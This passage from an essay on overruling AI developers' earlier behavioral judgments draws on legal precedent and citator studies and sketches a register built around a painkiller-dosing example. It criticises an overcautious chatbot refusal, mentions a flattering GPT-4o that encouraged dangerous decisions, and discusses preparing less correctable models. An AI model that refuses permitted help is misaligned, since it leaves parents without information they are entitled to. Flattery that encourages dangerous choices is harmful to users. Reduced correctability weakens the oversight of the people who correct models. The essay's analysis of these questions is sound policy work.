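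GPT-5 wrongly denied 55 of the 236 overrulings. Gemini 2.5 Pro more often gave a "don't know" answer, which is a safer failure because a system could pass the question to a person. GPT-5 also did worse on older decisions, naming the overruled case correctly in 82 percent of decisions since 1954 but only 35 percent of those from before 1882.

The results probably overstate the difficulty for AI cases, because those cases would be short and written in modern language, and because the models tested are more than a year old. But the test was too easy in one respect. Every pair involved a real overruling, so it couldn't measure how often a model would wrongly treat a valid precedent as overruled.

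To check whether a case has been overruled, lawyers use citators, services that list the later decisions citing a case and mark how those decisions treated it. The best known, Shepard's, began in 1873 as gummed slips that lawyers pasted beside the cases in their law books. The modern version uses colors. According to its publisher, LexisNexis, red means that a case is no longer good law, orange that its validity is in question, and yellow that it may have received negative treatment. Its rival KeyCite mainly uses red and yellow flags.

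Editors also assign finer labels, such as "criticized", "distinguished" or "overruled". In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether models could assign such labels to 239 citations. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79 percent of the time when the labels were grouped into five broad categories. It recognized only 21 of the 30 citations that marked a case as invalid.

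Human editors make mistakes too, and *Is it a "Good" Case?* (Niedringhaus, 2019) describes how one misidentified case can lead to errors about others. It also reviews a comparison of three citators, which found that search results depend mainly on which citator a lawyer uses. Citators can therefore pass on early mistakes themselves.

An incomplete record of which standards have been replaced may be worse than no record. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. Each model could see the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new standards. In one condition, it also saw a line from an official-looking record that omitted the replacement and so listed the old standard as in force.

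| Model | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The models could mostly work out the truth from the texts but trusted the record instead. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. When warned that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma again caught most of the cases it had stopped catching, but some false alarms also returned.

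*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool that left out the general body of case law because its builders couldn't reliably detect which decisions were no longer valid. They used lawyers' briefs and internal documents instead, including alerts about overturned cases. An AI developer could likewise show the model only the judgment now in force and keep the old one for human reviewers.

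### A register for AI cases

The register below is an illustration, and no developer is known to use such a system. It links a judgment to everything that depends on it. Suppose a developer decided in March that its chatbot should refuse to tell a parent how long to wait between two doses of a child's painkiller, then overruled that decision in November.

| Field | March entry | After the November review |
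|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Refuse and suggest a pharmacist | Give the interval printed on the package, ask about the child's age and other medicines, and say when to call a doctor |
| Reason | A wrong figure could harm a child | The figure is public, and a refusal leaves the parent guessing |
| Date | March 3 | November 9 |
| Author | Two policy staff | Five reviewers, including three pharmacists |
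| Dependents | 12 stored cases, one worked example, 600 preference labels, the model trained in May, and 40,000 of its answers | The same list, with a note on what happened to each |
| Status | In force | March judgment overruled; November judgment in force |
| Review date | September 3 | The following November, or earlier if the model's medical ability changes |

In the September review, 20 new judges consider the question without seeing the verdict or the reason for it. Seventeen of them would answer the parent. The developer then asks the five reviewers to write a replacement.

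The developer uses the list of dependents to decide what to check next. Reviewers rejudge the 12 stored cases and reverse nine. They keep the other three, which concern a child who has already swallowed too much, because the right reply is still to send the parent straight to emergency help. Deleting all 12 would have lost these three good judgments. Staff rewrite the worked example and the test prompts based on it. They also replace the 600 labels, because leaving them in place would mean adding about 4,200 new ones to reach the 80 percent in the earlier calculation.

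The May model still refuses, so the developer adds an instruction to answer such questions and records it in the register as temporary. Before training the next model, the developer discards the May model's answers about medicines and generates new ones. It tests the finished model on questions about doses, including some in the format of the old labels, and repeats the test after the next round of unrelated training. It removes the instruction only after the second test.

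The old entry stays in the register with its reason, so a later reviewer can see what went wrong and avoid repeating it. The new entry specifies what the developer rejected, which the Supreme Court never did for *Korematsu*. Given what Shah and colleagues found, a case whose status nobody has checked should be marked "not checked" and never "in force".

The register can record that a model trained on 600 labels, but not what else the model learned from them. It also can't correct the labels that another company copied, although that company could at least learn from a published register that the labels were wrong. Someone has to keep the register up to date, since an outdated one would mislead the models that consult it.

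### Who may overrule?

At present the developer decides whether to overrule a judgment. Its staff know how the training works and can act quickly. But they may be reviewing their own judgments, and they answer to an employer that is affected more directly by some results of a mistake, such as bad publicity, than by others, such as a parent's wasted evening.

Public input can bring in people with different standards. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. It reported that respondents largely agreed with the Spec and that it had changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. The public's role was still advisory, because OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on.

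A survey can show that most people find a refusal patronizing, but it is less useful for a question about drug doses, since a random sample of 1,000 people would probably include at most one pharmacist. For such questions, a developer would need to seek out people with relevant knowledge and people affected by the old judgment.

An outside body could hear complaints from people who don't use the system at all, and it would have less reason to defend the original decision. But it couldn't retrain a model, so it would depend on the company to carry out its rulings, as the Supreme Court depended on reluctant states to desegregate their schools after *Brown*. Without access to the register and to the tests made after retraining, it would have to take the company's word that the correction had worked.

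These roles can be combined. Anyone might be allowed to challenge a judgment, an outside body might be able to force a review, and the company might make the final decision and publish its reasons. This arrangement seems weakest for judgments that restrain the company itself, such as a rule against favoring its own products, because the company isn't really bound by a judgment it can overrule alone.

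### Preparing the replacement in advance

Much of the difficulty of overruling a judgment comes from starting late. Forethought proposes that companies build "transition infrastructure" for important behaviors they may later want to change. They would write an alternative specification, consult the people who must approve it, and prepare training data, reinforcement learning environments, and tests for the new behavior. They could then train a smaller internal model on the alternative to find its problems, and release it to a limited group so that the public isn't surprised.

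For the painkiller case, this might mean writing both replies in March and keeping test questions for each, so that the November change would begin with a tested alternative. Forethought has larger changes in mind, such as making models less ready to accept human correction, if that turns out to be wise. It argues that even a short delay could matter if AI systems were improving one another within weeks.

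That example also shows the risk of having a tested alternative ready, which speeds up bad changes as well as good ones. Forethought acknowledges that its view of corrigibility is disputed, and a company that had already prepared a less correctable model could switch to it under pressure before outsiders had time to object. Preparation is probably safest if the decision to use the alternative stays separate from the work of building it.

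### How hard should overruling be?

OpenAI says it wants the Model Spec to evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target". One source of instability is chance in who gets to vote. Suppose the public is evenly divided on a verdict, and each year a new random panel of 100 people votes on whether to overrule it. If a simple majority is enough, the panel will overrule the verdict about 46 percent of the time, even though nobody's opinion has changed. If overruling takes 60 votes, that falls to about 3 percent.

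| Share of the public that wants the change | Chance of overruling with 51 votes | Chance of overruling with 60 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 3% |
| 55% | 82% | 18% |
| 70% | nearly 100% | 99% |

The higher threshold hardly delays a change that 70 percent of people want. But when only 55 percent want a change, the old judgment usually survives, and only because it came first, so a threshold that protects stability also produces some lock-in.

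Deliberate harmful changes are a greater danger than noise. A new owner might want a chatbot to favor a political party, or a new majority might want it to stop treating an unpopular minority fairly. If overruling takes only one signature or one vote, either could quickly undo a judgment that took years to get right. Requiring a high threshold for every change would block those changes, but it would also have protected the evasive refusals of 2022.

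A fair threshold for overruling a judgment should depend on the kind of mistake. One reviewer and a second opinion should be enough to correct a slip. Replacing a wrong standard needs more, including judges who don't already accept the standard and a written explanation of why the old reasoning is wrong.

It would also have to compare the harm of waiting with the harm of a wrong change. If a chatbot is encouraging dangerous decisions, as the flattering GPT-4o did, the developer should be able to suspend the old behavior without waiting for a panel. It could do so with an instruction or an earlier model, and the suspension would expire unless a fuller review confirmed it. Setting a lower threshold for temporary changes than for permanent ones would allow a quick response without letting a panicked decision become the next precedent. Changes that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's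 weights, should be treated as permanent.

People's reliance on an earlier judgment is also a reason not to overrule it, but a developer can often address this by giving notice and a transition period instead of keeping the mistake. A proposal that increases the power of the people making it should face a higher threshold than one that gives up some of their power. A company should therefore find it easy to stop refusing parents' questions about medicine and hard to drop a rule of impartiality toward its own chief executive.
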